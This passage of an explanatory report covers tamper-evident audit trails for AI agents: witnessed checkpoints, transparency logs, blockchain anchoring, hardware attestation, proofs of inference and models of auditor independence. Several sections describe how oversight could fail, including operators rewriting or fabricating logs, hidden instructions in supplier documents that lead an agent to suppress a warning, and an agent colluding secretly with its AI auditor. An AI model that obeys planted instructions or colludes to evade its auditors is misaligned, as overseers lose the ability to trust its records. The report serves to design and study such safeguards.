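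Readers could detect a split view by comparing checkpoints, a practice known as gossip. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording agent runs, traces the problem to Certificate Transparency, whose designers recognised the danger of a split view but left the details of gossip for later. *Think Global, Act Local* (Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues, 2020) found that most proposed systems still depended on gossip, and that the few existing protocols weren't suited to near-term deployment. The client and the regulator reading an agent's log may not know of each other, in which case they couldn't compare checkpoints directly.

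A witness makes the comparison for them:

1. The operator sends the witness a new signed checkpoint, together with a consistency proof from the last checkpoint the witness signed.
2. The witness verifies the proof. If the new log doesn't extend the old one, the witness refuses to sign and keeps the evidence.
3. Otherwise, the witness countersigns the checkpoint and stores it.
4. Readers accept a log only if it matches a countersigned checkpoint.

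The firm can now get a countersignature for the three-email history or the four-email history, but not for both. A reader who receives the other version will find that it has no valid countersignature.

A dishonest witness could still sign both histories, but using several witnesses reduces this risk. If readers require signatures from three out of five, two conflicting histories need six signatures between them, so at least one witness has to sign both. *NovaFabric* uses a group of witnesses this way for each customer's log. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes a logging system with Merkle trees and signed roots but no witness or gossip, and acknowledges that the system provides only local evidence.

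Bindschaedler and colleagues included ten split histories in their tampering test. Neither the chain nor the Merkle trees detected any of them, because each history was valid by itself. Comparing the second history with the first history's roots, which had been stored on a blockchain, exposed all ten.

Readers also need to know in advance which log to expect. Otherwise the firm could register two logs under different names, keep a different history in each, and later present the one that suited it as the only log. A contract between the firm and its client can prevent this by naming the log and the key that signs its checkpoints.

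### Four outside anchors

An anchor is an outside place where the operator deposits checkpoints. The main options differ in whom outsiders have to trust. With any of them, the operator can still rewrite records that no checkpoint covers yet, and the last column of the table shows what determines how long it has to do so.

| Anchor | Who or what outsiders must trust | Cost | How long records stay open to change |
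|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamping authority | The authority's clock and signing key | Low per record | Until the next timestamp |
| Transparency log | The log's operator, or the witnesses who countersign its checkpoints | Low per record | Until the log registers the next checkpoint |
| Customer or commercial witness | The witness to keep checkpoints and not collude with the operator | Almost no storage; any commercial fee is extra | Until the agreed delivery, often an hour or a day |
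| Public blockchain | The network to stay available and keep its history | $0.23 to $68,850 per 100,000 records, depending on the network and frequency | 10 seconds to 17 minutes in the modelled cases, plus confirmation time |

The two "low" ratings come from Bindschaedler and colleagues, who measured costs only for the blockchain and left a direct comparison for future work.

A **timestamping authority** receives a hash and returns a signed token containing the hash and the time. The authority never sees the record. The token is good evidence that the record existed by that time, so the operator can't write it a month later and backdate it. But the authority will timestamp any hash it receives. An operator that learns of a problem in the afternoon could prepare two versions of the day's log, have both timestamped at midnight and decide later which to show. To prevent this, someone other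 than the operator has to keep the list of tokens.

A **transparency log** keeps such a list. The IETF's SCITT architecture, a general design for these logs, became a proposed standard in June 2026. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes it. The operator signs a statement, which could be a checkpoint, and submits it to a transparency service. The service verifies the signature, applies its published admission rules, adds the statement to an append-only log and returns a receipt. A receipt is a signed inclusion proof that anyone can check offline. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues) defines the receipt format, which can also hold consistency proofs.

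The service must not change, delete or reorder registered statements, and it must show everyone the same sequence. The standard lets each service choose how to guarantee this. A receipt alone shows only that a statement was in some version of the log, so readers who distrust the service still need witnesses or have to compare what it showed them with what it showed others. An operator can register one statement with several services, so that a single dishonest service can't erase it, and can register only a hash of sensitive material. Birkholz and colleagues wrote the standard for software supply chains, but they expect the design to work for other kinds of statement.

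Operators can already use a public transparency log for agent runs. *hark* has anchored a run in the log of Sigstore, a public service for software signatures, and confirmed the entry from a second machine. Msebenzi cautions that an operator must not describe such a run as "third-party attested", because the log stores whatever it receives without checking what the agent did.

A **customer or commercial witness** is the simplest option to set up. The operator emails its client a signed checkpoint every evening, and the client saves it. This protects the client well. It also helps convince a court or regulator, because the client can't forge the operator's signature. Without a signature, the operator could deny having sent the checkpoint.

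Operators of different agents can also witness each other's logs. Schneier and Kelsey proposed that machines exchange their latest log hashes and that each record the other's hash in its own log. To alter a machine's old records undetected, someone would then also have to change the matching entries on every machine it had exchanged hashes with.

A **public blockchain** is a ledger that many computers maintain together, so no single company can quietly remove an entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that it is the only one of these anchors that works when two organisations in a dispute never agreed on a trusted third party. This is right about where the checkpoint is stored, but the parties still have to know which blockchain account belongs to the recorder, and they must get the records elsewhere because the blockchain holds only hashes. A firm and a client with a contract can more easily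 name a witness in it, and Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a timestamping authority or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler in such cases. A blockchain is most useful between strangers, for example when one company's agent delegates work to another's without prior agreement.

### The gap before the next checkpoint

If an operator sends checkpoints at midnight and the agent emails a confidential file at 10:00, the operator has fourteen hours to rewrite the log. Sharif recommends storing a hash of each completed session in a separate append-only system. If a session lasts a week, the operator has up to a week to rewrite its records before they are hashed.

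Shorter gaps between anchorings cost more. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured how much gas, the unit for computing fees, 100 deposits used on a test network. They then projected the price of anchoring 100,000 records on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and on a layer 2, a cheaper network that settles its transactions on Ethereum. They assumed the agent produces one record per second.

| Records per checkpoint | Gap | Ethereum | Layer 2 |
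|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $688.50 | $0.23 |

At that rate, 100,000 records are about 28 hours of activity, so a checkpoint every 100 seconds would cost roughly $2 a day on the layer 2 network. The prices are based on assumed network fees and a price of $2,500 for Ethereum's currency, both of which can change quickly. Many layer 2 networks also rely on a single company to order transactions. If its service fails, the operator has to submit the checkpoint through the main network or accept a longer gap between checkpoints.

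The protections add little work on the operator's own machine. With them, each record took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging in the same test. The protections therefore added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per record, although the paper's summary presents the totals as the added overhead. Every hundredth record completes a batch, and the recorder then needs up to about 30 milliseconds to build the tree and sign the blockchain transaction. Sending the transaction takes further time, which the test didn't measure, but the agent doesn't have to wait for it. Most of the records were synthetic, but the researchers also replayed 38 events from real coding agents, and the full system added about 14 microseconds to each.

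*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* proposes an architecture but does not test it. Its most useful suggestion on timing is to vary the gap between writing a record and anchoring it according to risk. Brömme would anchor high-impact events, such as external tool calls, human approvals and permission changes, individually or immediately, and anchor routine messages in periodic batches. This adds little overhead and shortens the gap for the records an operator would most want to change, but somebody has to decide beforehand which events are high-impact.

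An operator could also delay a checkpoint to edit the log first. A fixed schedule exposes the delay only if somebody checks that each checkpoint arrives on time. The client therefore needs to store the checkpoints it receives and set up an alert for late ones.

Even checkpoints made promptly do not establish the order of events. Brömme notes that when several agents submit hashes at once, their order on the blockchain may reflect fees and network delays, so the records need their own sequence numbers. Checkpoints also cannot expose an entry that was false before its first checkpoint, because the entry will match every later one.

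### Write-once storage

Many firms protect logs with write-once storage, which accepts new data but doesn't let anyone change or delete what is already stored. Early versions were recordable CDs and paper printouts. Schneier and Kelsey considered such hardware necessary to prevent deletion, because cryptography can only reveal it.

This approach is weak because the operator owns the device. The operator decides what to record, and can destroy the disk, claim a hardware failure, or write an edited history to a second disk and present that one. An auditor who first sees the disk a year later cannot tell whether it is the original. Crosby and Wallach made a similar objection to commercial write-only appliances, whose security depends on the appliance working correctly. In Brömme's terms, an append-only log inside the operator's own domain leaves the operator among the parties an outsider has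 to trust.

Write-once storage still protects well against a compromised agent or an employee without physical access. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider it sufficient for internal audits when combined with a hash chain. It also complements an outside checkpoint, which shows that somebody changed record 2 but doesn't contain the original text. If the firm has lost every other copy, the auditor can recover the original from the write-once copy and use the checkpoint to confirm that the disk is genuine. For disputes with the operator, an outsider should hold the write-once copy too, encrypted if it is confidential.

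### A working example: halo-record

*halo-record* is a small open-source package that adds a hash chain to an agent's log. Its developer, Brian Kuan, previously worked at a company that helps firms pass security audits. The package is intended for vendors whose customers ask what an agent did with their data (Zorz, 2026, *Halo-record*). The vendor hands over a log that the customer can check without a key or an account.

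The package works much like the four-record example. It writes each tool call, model call and approval as one line in a file, along with the hash of the previous line. The first line has 64 zeros in place of that hash. In the demonstration, a user deletes a line from the file and reloads the report, which then flags the log as altered.

The project's page advertises "the audit trail the vendor runs but cannot edit", but it also acknowledges that an operator can delete a bad day's records and rebuild the chain, or never write a record at all, and the chain will still be consistent. Kuan's *Show HN* post announcing the package on the forum Hacker News likewise states that a self-held chain proves that nobody edited the records but not that nobody omitted any.

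Commenters objected that this still concedes too little, because a vendor that holds the whole chain can edit a record and recompute the later hashes as easily as it can delete a record. The third column of hashes in the four-record example shows that they were right. A chain held by the vendor detects edits only by people who can't or don't recompute the later hashes, and the edit in the demonstration is of that kind. Kuan agreed with a commenter that the protection comes from publishing entries promptly, and compared this to a schedule of checkpoints.

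The package therefore includes a witness function, which sends only the number of records and the latest hash. This keeps the customer's data private, but a witness in a split-view defence also receives a short consistency proof, which shows that the new hash extends the old one. A plain chain has no such proof, so the witness can't check this on receipt. An auditor has to check it later by recomputing the chain and comparing it with each stored hash.

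*halo-record* calls the result of this check a "completeness verdict", which overstates what it shows. The check detects the deletion of records that a checkpoint already covers, but not the failure to log an email in the first place. The recorder also runs inside the agent's process, so the vendor can leave a tool's actions unrecorded.

By default, the example command saves the witness data to a local file. Kuan acknowledges that a witness run by the vendor proves nothing to the customer, and plans to fund the project by hosting a witness. One commenter noted that no well-known organisation offers this service yet. Kuan thinks vendors will accept outside checkpoints if customers make them a condition of buying. A customer with that much bargaining power could also ask the vendor to send it signed checkpoints directly on a fixed schedule, which the customer would then store.

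## Proving which software produced a record

A witness can show that nobody changed a record after its first checkpoint, but not that the record was true to begin with. Suppose the firm in the March example modifies its recorder to add a log entry for every email with an attachment, stating that the agent first checked the file for personal data when it did not. The recorder signs the entry, and the witness receives the checkpoint a second later. Every signature and hash will verify from then on. Because a document check happens entirely inside the firm, there may be no counterpart record to contradict the entry.

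To detect an entry that was fabricated before it was committed, an auditor needs evidence about the program that wrote it. Remote attestation lets someone check from a distance which software a machine started, without trusting the machine's owner.

### How remote attestation works

The recorder has to run in a protected execution environment, an area of a machine that the processor isolates from everything else on it. As *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains, the hardware encrypts the program's memory so that even the operating system cannot read it. Intel, AMD and Arm each have a version. For the firm's recorder, attestation could work like this:

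1. The firm publishes the recorder's source code and settings. A reviewer builds the program from them and computes a hash of the result, the expected measurement.
2. The firm starts the recorder in the protected environment, and the hardware hashes what it loads. This is the actual measurement.
3. The recorder generates a pair of signing keys inside the environment. The private key never leaves it.
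4. The auditor sends a nonce, a random number for one-time use. The chip signs a report containing the actual measurement, the recorder's public key and the nonce.
5. The auditor checks that the chip's signature traces back to the manufacturer, that the nonce is the right one and that the two measurements match.
6. The recorder signs each record with its private key, and the auditor checks the signatures with the public key from the report.

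If the firm adds code to the recorder that invents document checks, the recorder's measurement changes. The firm can still run the modified version, but a genuine chip should not sign a report that gives the expected measurement for that version.

The recorder must also observe events directly. If an unprotected harness falsely reports that a document check took place, an attested recorder will still sign the report. The firm therefore has to either run the harness inside the protected environment too or attest a component that observes the action itself, such as the mail gateway.

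### Who checks the evidence

The IETF's RATS architecture (RFC 9334, 2023) names the parts of this process. The recorder is the Attester, and the chip's signed report is Evidence. The expected measurements are Reference Values, and the statements in which the manufacturer vouches for its chips are Endorsements. A Verifier compares the Evidence with the Reference Values and Endorsements, then issues an Attestation Result. The auditor can act as the Verifier, as in step 5, or rely on someone else's result.

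Kuehlewind and Birkholz use these roles in their audit architecture. A record can contain the Evidence, the Attestation Result or a reference to either. An Attestation Result alone is weak if the operator runs the Verifier and chooses the Reference Values, because the operator could then approve any recorder. For deployments that must withstand a compromised Verifier, the draft calls for a second appraisal against independent Reference Values, which is possible only if somebody has kept the Evidence. If there is no Evidence, the draft allows that fact to be included in the record.

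Their draft also uses "attestation" for an agent's signature on its own statement, which it ranks as the lowest level of assurance. An auditor who reads that a record is "attested" therefore has to check whether hardware was involved.

Verifiers can also have faults. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) reports a problem with nonces in Veraison, a set of open-source components for checking attestation. A Verifier that handles nonces badly may accept an old report as current.

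### Combining attestation with a witnessed log

In Kuehlewind and Birkholz's design, attestation establishes whether a record is authentic, and a transparency log establishes whether it existed as claimed. Auditors may require either, both or neither. The two methods expose different acts by the operator:

| Act | Does an attested recorder expose it? | Does a witnessed log expose it? |
|---|---|---|
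| Running a recorder that invents entries | Yes | No |
| Editing a signed record later | Yes, because the operator lacks the key | Yes, if a checkpoint covers the record |
| Restarting the recorder from an old snapshot to create a second history | Not by itself | Yes, if a checkpoint covers the first history |
| Sending an email by a route that avoids the recorder | No | No |

An auditor who arrives a year later never sent a nonce, so they cannot tell from a valid report alone when the chip signed it. If the operator registered the report in a transparency log at the time, the log's receipt proves that the report existed by then.

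### Attested audits and attested agents

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a system to prove that a particular model earned a particular score on a safety test. The model's owner and the auditor load their encrypted material into a protected environment, which runs the test. The system then publishes a signed report in a transparency log, tying the hashes of the model, test code and data to the score. Users can later get a similar report tying their prompt and the reply to the tested model, which is close to an attested record of a model call.

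The researchers ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, using 500 prompts in each of three tests. On four processor cores, the model produced 1.84 tokens a second inside the enclave and 2.04 outside it, a slowdown of about 10%. The enclave run cost 2.2 times as much per token, mainly because it needed a larger machine.

Running the model in a CPU enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on a GPU. The paper's introduction puts the ratio at 21.7, but according to the paper's own prices, that is the ratio for the CPU run without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with built-in protection to reduce the overhead to about five times. A recorder does not need a GPU, so attesting only the recorder should cost much less than attesting the model.

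*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a system that attests an agent's tool calls. An auditing agent in a protected environment reads a company's private code and answers an outsider's true-or-false questions about it. The chip's report contains the agent's measurement and public key. The company and the agent each add every tool call and result to a hash chain and sign it, so neither can later deny what the agent read. Rowstron tested the system on 21 codebases from published research, checking five properties described in the papers. In control tests that paired papers with the wrong codebases, the agent distinguished the mismatches from the genuine pairs.

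The company can still plant text in its files telling the agent to ignore errors. The chain preserves that text as evidence but does not stop the agent from obeying it. If the agent sends its questions to a larger model outside the environment, the report identifies the agent's code but not the model that did the reasoning.

Other systems attest more of the agent. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes Omega, which produces a report covering the agent's code, models and policy, the user's input and the result. Omega saves time by measuring only components it has not measured before. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes AEGIS (which shares its name with Yuan and colleagues' gateway), a system for supercomputers that attests whether an agent's observed actions fit its authorised job. This is closer to what an auditor wants to know, but the result depends on how well the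 system's rules describe the job.

### Proving which model wrote a reply

Verifiable inference replaces trust in a chip with a mathematical proof. A provider publishes a commitment to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It then attaches a proof to a reply, showing that this model produced the reply from a given prompt.

In Dai and colleagues' experiment, a modified harness added a paragraph that the model never wrote. If every model message had needed such a proof, that paragraph would have lacked one. The operator could get a proof by asking the model to repeat the paragraph, but the proof would also cover that request, which would not match the prompt in the record.

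Until recently, proving which model produced an output took too much computing time to be practical. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds to prove one token from a 7-billion-parameter model. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype it tested on the 400-billion-parameter model Llama 4 Maverick. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a speed of about 110 tokens a second on one H100 GPU, or roughly nine seconds of GPU time for a 1,024-token request. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from Llama 4 Maverick.

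Two other systems appeared in the same month. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves whole replies, including the random selection of words. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) leaves the provider's normal software unchanged and proves only randomly chosen parts of the computation.

| System | Largest proof reported | Cost | Weakness as audit evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 1,024 tokens, 400 billion parameters | 72 to 94 times the GPU time of ordinary prompt processing | By default it checks one token per request |
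| Sable | 16,384 tokens, 32 billion parameters | 41 to 50 times the time of its own serving engine | About 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights |
| FlashProve-Next | A full proof for 0.6 billion parameters, with partial tests on larger models | 450 seconds of GPU time for the full proof | Its default settings tolerate changes to almost half the tokens |

The two multiples have different baselines, so they can't be used to tell which system needs less computation. Checking a proof is much faster than producing one. A FlashProve proof takes about 17 seconds to check on a 24-thread processor without a GPU.

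These proofs fit agent records poorly so far. The proofs in FlashProve and Sable cover a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, but providers normally serve models with floating-point arithmetic, and the two versions can choose different words. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the first choice of FlashProve's version at every position. An operator that wants strict proofs would therefore have to run the provable version in production, rather than add proofs to its existing logs. Solberg notes that a truncated reply still verifies in FlashProve as a shorter reply, so a missing final tool call could go unnoticed.

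FlashProve-Next avoids the arithmetic problem, but its tolerance is too loose for this purpose. It is meant to catch a provider that runs a cheaper model. Song explicitly excludes small changes to the output, and replacing the recipient of an email changes only a few tokens.

Some checks need less computation than a full proof but rely more on assumptions, so their guarantee is weaker. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to a computation in 5.8 milliseconds, while a full proof for a 7-billion-parameter model took 388 seconds. It assumes that different models produce distinguishable internal values. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports that its method adds less than 1% to the provider's work. Either method could become practical for routine records before full proofs do.

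### What attestation leaves open

Attestation identifies a program but does not show that the program behaves well. A recorder with a bug can match the expected measurement and still lose the same entries every time. According to *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), an attested agent can still acquire new tools without anyone noticing. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a safety package that silently failed to load most of its rules, a fault that attesting the package would not have revealed. The measurement has to cover the settings and rules in force, including any that load after startup.

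The evidence also depends on the hardware maker. Song objects that attestation moves trust to the maker's root keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing or memory access. Schnabl and colleagues cite published side-channel attacks, active attacks and attacks that interfere with memory addressing. Anyone who extracts a recorder's private key can sign false records that look attested. Because an attestation report includes the software version, auditors can at least reject versions with known flaws.

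The maker and the host may also be the same company. Amazon makes the Nitro hardware and runs the cloud around it, so attestation there gives no protection against Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on hardware from several makers, so that each party can choose which report to trust. But then one broken environment is enough to leak the confidential data.

A recorder that works correctly can still receive false data from an outside tool. If an airline's system confirms a booking that does not exist, the attested record will contain the false confirmation, and only a check with the airline would reveal the error. Proofs of inference have the same limit, and Song excludes the truth of tool outputs from what FlashProve-Next guarantees.

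Finally, an outsider needs a published measurement to compare with the chip's report. Schnabl and colleagues publish the software image and build scripts so that anyone can reproduce their measurement. A provider that keeps its software closed may publish no measurement. If a provider publishes a measurement but not the source code, an auditor can tell when the software changes but not what it does.

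### A minimum for every agent or only for some

Ghanem and Al-Bander's provisional minimums require attested or proved records only for safety-critical uses; signed and witnessed records are enough for other high-risk uses. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* similarly reserves full proofs of inference, which take about 120 seconds per interaction, for cases such as financial settlement. Kuehlewind and Birkholz leave the choice to auditors but expect attestation for consequential records.

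The main argument for this restraint is that attestation requires particular hardware, software that others can rebuild, and someone to maintain the list of approved measurements. Small operators may have none of these.

The argument for a wider requirement is that an operator can fabricate a record as easily for a minor agent as for a critical one. Ghanem and Al-Bander's own model supports this. For each of the four fault types they first consider, an audit at the high-risk minimum finds and reports at least 45.8% of the faults the agent missed. When they add a fifth type, fabrication before commitment, the worst case falls to zero. The 45.8% depends on assumed values, but the zero follows from the model's rule that only attested or proved records can expose this fault.

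That rule is too strict for actions that leave a trace elsewhere. A bank statement can expose an invented payment without special hardware, even if the firm's recorder signed the entry and a witness stored it. Attestation matters most for entries that favour the operator and that no outside record can confirm, such as a document check or an internal policy decision. Risk class alone is therefore a poor basis for deciding where to require attestation. A low-risk agent may produce many such entries, while a bank can confirm most of what a payment agent did. Every operator could still state, for each record, whether hardware evidence of its origin exists.

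## Independence of the auditor and how the conditions combine

Signatures, checkpoints and hardware reports are useful only if somebody examines them, and the examiner can be compromised too. An auditor may depend on the operator for its fees, or it may be an AI agent built on the same model as the agent it is checking. Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol, published in September 2026 and revised in November, grades an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three axes.

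| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What auditor and agent share | Which tampering the evidence withstands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | The same model, prompts, guardrails, tools and hosting | None, because it is the agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | Tools, guardrails or hosting, with a different model version | Edits by the agent, because the provider keeps the logs |
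| 2 | A separate organisation that the operator hires and pays | At most a cloud host, with a different vendor, model family and tools | Later edits by the operator, host or provider, because the records are signed and witnessed |
| 3 | A body that a third party, such as a regulator or insurer, appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No trained component, with a separate route to the data and full disclosure of components | Fabrication before the first checkpoint, because the records are attested or proved |

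Guardrails are filters that block unwanted inputs or outputs. An auditor can reach grade 3 for shared components by using either fixed rules that anyone can rerun or a group of models from several other vendors.

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. If an outside firm (2) uses another vendor's model (2) but reads logs that the provider could have rewritten (1), the audit gets a 1. Similarly, if the auditor's opinion depends on a single unsigned provider log, the evidence grade drops to 1, even if a hundred other records are witnessed. If either side refuses to disclose its components, the grade for sharing can't exceed 1. A named person, never an AI system, must sign the opinion.

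An auditor that contains no model can still share sources of error with the agent. Suppose a hand-written script matches invoices to orders, but reads them through the same connector as the agent. If the connector cuts off long files, both miss the same lines. The person who wrote the script and the person who configured the agent may also have misunderstood the purchasing rules in the same way.

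### Why a second model may miss the same fault

A supplier could hide an instruction in a delivery note telling an agent that checks invoices to ignore a mismatch it would otherwise report. If the agent obeys, an auditor agent from the same model family may obey too if it reads the same note.

Ghanem and Al-Bander express this risk as a correlation, r, between the faults the agent misses and the faults the auditor misses. At 0, a miss by one has no bearing on whether the other misses. If the agent misses a fault with probability pA and the auditor with probability pB, then:

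`P(both miss) = pA × pB + r × √(pA × (1 − pA) × pB × (1 − pB))`

Suppose two checkers, one of them the auditor, each miss one fault in ten. If their misses are uncorrelated, both miss 1% of faults. With a correlation of 1, both miss the same 10%, so the auditor adds nothing. With a correlation of 0.44, both miss about 5%, roughly five times as many as with no correlation.

Adding more auditors with the same correlation helps less than one might expect. The effective number of independent auditors among n is:

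`n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)`

Nine auditors with a correlation of 0.44 therefore count as about two independent auditors, and adding more at the same correlation cannot raise that count above 1/0.44, or about 2.3.

The 0.44 comes indirectly from an experiment in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.391, which makes the effective number of votes 2.18. Ghanem and Al-Bander derived 0.44 from that number, rounded to two. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

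### Whether another vendor's model is different enough

The grades for shared components assume that changing the vendor makes a large difference. The evidence for this is mixed.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On two leaderboards, models from the same company made the same errors about 2 to 7 percentage points more often, after adjusting for accuracy and other traits. Accurate models also tended to make the same errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors became more similar as models became more capable.

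In newer models, the vendor seems to matter even less. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two answers was better. Among leading models, errors had a mean correlation of 0.42 between models from different providers and 0.40 between three Gemini models. A panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as 1.41 independent judges. Adding five smaller open-weight models to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.88 to 3.83. But this mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the GPT, Claude and Grok panel, so an auditor chosen only for being different may be less accurate.

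Studies of reviewing give more support for changing models. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors across 30 samples of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by a Claude model. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant, so the benefit may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one. In *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), models from OpenAI, Google and xAI missed different defects in a small public test, but together they found every planted defect.

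Models are also not consistently lenient towards their own family. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), which used models to judge customer-service agents, Claude Opus 5.5 was lenient towards a Claude agent's failures, and GPT-6 Sol was lenient towards GPT-4o's. But GPT-5 mini, also from OpenAI, was harder on GPT-4o.

None of these studies tested an AI auditor on an agent's audit trail. They do suggest that adding a second vendor's model is useful but does not reliably ensure independence. A fixed rule is safer than a model for questions the rule can settle, such as whether an invoice matches an order.

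### How the 5.9% figure arises

Ghanem and Al-Bander used these ideas to calculate how many faults different audits would find. Their best-known result is for an ordinary internal audit, in which a company's audit team runs a second agent from the same model family on the provider's logs. This audit finds and reports 5.9% of the faults that the first agent missed, counting only faults that leave a trace in those logs.

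The calculation is easiest to follow with 1,000 faults:

1. The first agent misses 10% of them, or 100.
2. Of those 100 misses, 90% have a cause that the two agents share, so the auditor misses the same 90.
3. The agent missed the other 10 for reasons of its own. The auditor catches nearly all of these, about 9.9, so its catch rate is 9.9% of the 100.
4. The internal team reports a fault it has found with probability 0.6, and 0.6 × 9.9% is 5.9%.

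Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the 10%, the 90% and the 0.6 rather than measuring them, and the result follows by arithmetic. The result also covers only what the second agent contributes, so an audit team that tested some transactions by hand would find more.

They chose similar values for the other grades:

| Grade | Share of misses with a shared cause | Chance that the auditor reports a fault it found |
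|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.6 |
| 2 | 46% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 5% | 1.0 |

Only the 46% is empirical, since it follows from the correlation of 0.44 among the nine judges. Even this share is large by engineering standards. The expected share under IEC 61508, an international safety standard, is about 0.5% to 5% for electronic systems that engineers deliberately made different from each other.

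### Eight audits compared

The study covers four faults in a purchasing agent's work: a hidden instruction that suppresses a warning, a duplicate invoice with altered payment details, an operator who rewrites the log, and secret coordination between the agent and the auditing agent. Under the model's assumptions, provider logs can reveal only the first two. An auditor needs tamper-evident records to find the other two.

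The table gives the percentage of missed faults that each audit would find and report. The worst case is the fault that the audit handles least well, which is the one a dishonest operator would choose. The three grades are for control, sharing and evidence, in that order.

| Audit | Grades | Overall | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reviews itself | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Internal team, same model family, provider logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 3.0% | 0% |
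| Outside firm, same model family, witnessed logs | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 29.2% | 8.9% |
| Regulator's auditor, no shared components, provider logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 46.5% | 0% |
| Internal team, no shared components, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 55.8% | 51.6% |
| Provisional minimum for high-risk uses | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 56.9% | 45.8% |
| Outside firm, no shared components, attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 83.7% | 77.3% |
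| Regulator's auditor, no shared components, attested records | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 93.0% | 85.9% |

The regulator's auditor who reads only provider logs has the top grade on two axes. This auditor finds 85.9% of the hidden instructions and all the duplicate invoices, but no rewritten logs and no secret coordination. The zero for rewritten logs follows from the assumption that a rewritten provider log looks genuine, and it doesn't depend on any of the chosen percentages. In practice, a regulator could also ask the supplier or the bank for its records and might then notice the rewrite, so regulators have good reason not to rely on the provider's logs alone.

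An internal team with different technology and attested records scores 51.6% in the worst case, about six times as much as an outside firm that uses the agent's own model family. This result depends heavily on the reporting probability. If the internal team reported only one in ten of the faults it found, its score would fall to 8.6%, slightly below the outside firm's. A team might well report that rarely when a fault implicated its own management, even if it usually reported routine faults such as duplicate invoices.

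Improving a single axis can also leave the worst case unchanged. When all three axes are at grade 1, a better-placed auditor or more distinct technology leaves the worst case at zero, because rewritten logs still go unnoticed. Raising only the evidence grade increases the worst case to 17.4%. In this model, an operator with ordinary logs should improve its evidence before paying for a more independent auditor.

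### How far the results depend on the assumptions

Ghanem and Al-Bander varied their chosen values to see which results would still hold. The 5.9% figure ranged from 2.0% to 15.7% when they varied the share of common misses between 80% and 95% and the reporting probability between 0.4 and 0.8. They advise against quoting any of the percentages as a detection rate for a real system.

The highest scores depend on the 5% in the bottom row of the table of assumptions. A fixed rule can reliably match invoices, but it can't recognise a hidden instruction or secret coordination. For those faults, the 5% is right only if a group of models from different vendors shares almost no blind spots with the agent, which is hard to believe given the correlations that Hossain and colleagues measured. When Ghanem and Al-Bander replaced the 5% with the 46% from grade 2 for these faults, the score for the outside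 firm with attested records fell from 77.3% to 45.8%, and the score for the regulator's auditor with attested records fell from 85.9% to 50.9%. These lower figures are probably the better guide. The outside firm still scored far above the ordinary internal audit, which still had a worst case of zero.

They also moved the four shares of common misses closer together, to represent the case where changing vendors makes less difference than the grades suggest. At the 10% miss rate, the ranking of the eight audits stayed the same when the differences shrank by a quarter but changed when they shrank by half.

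The finding that a large panel can't make up for shared technology is also uncertain. In the model, some faults defeat every auditor that shares the agent's components, so adding auditors stops helping after three or four. Taiko Toeda, who replicated the study, pointed out that the available data aren't enough to establish this. Misses can also be correlated because some faults are harder for every auditor to detect, even if none is undetectable. Both explanations fit the same figures for pairs of auditors, but for a panel of nine, the first predicts that 4.64% of faults escape and the second predicts 0.94%.

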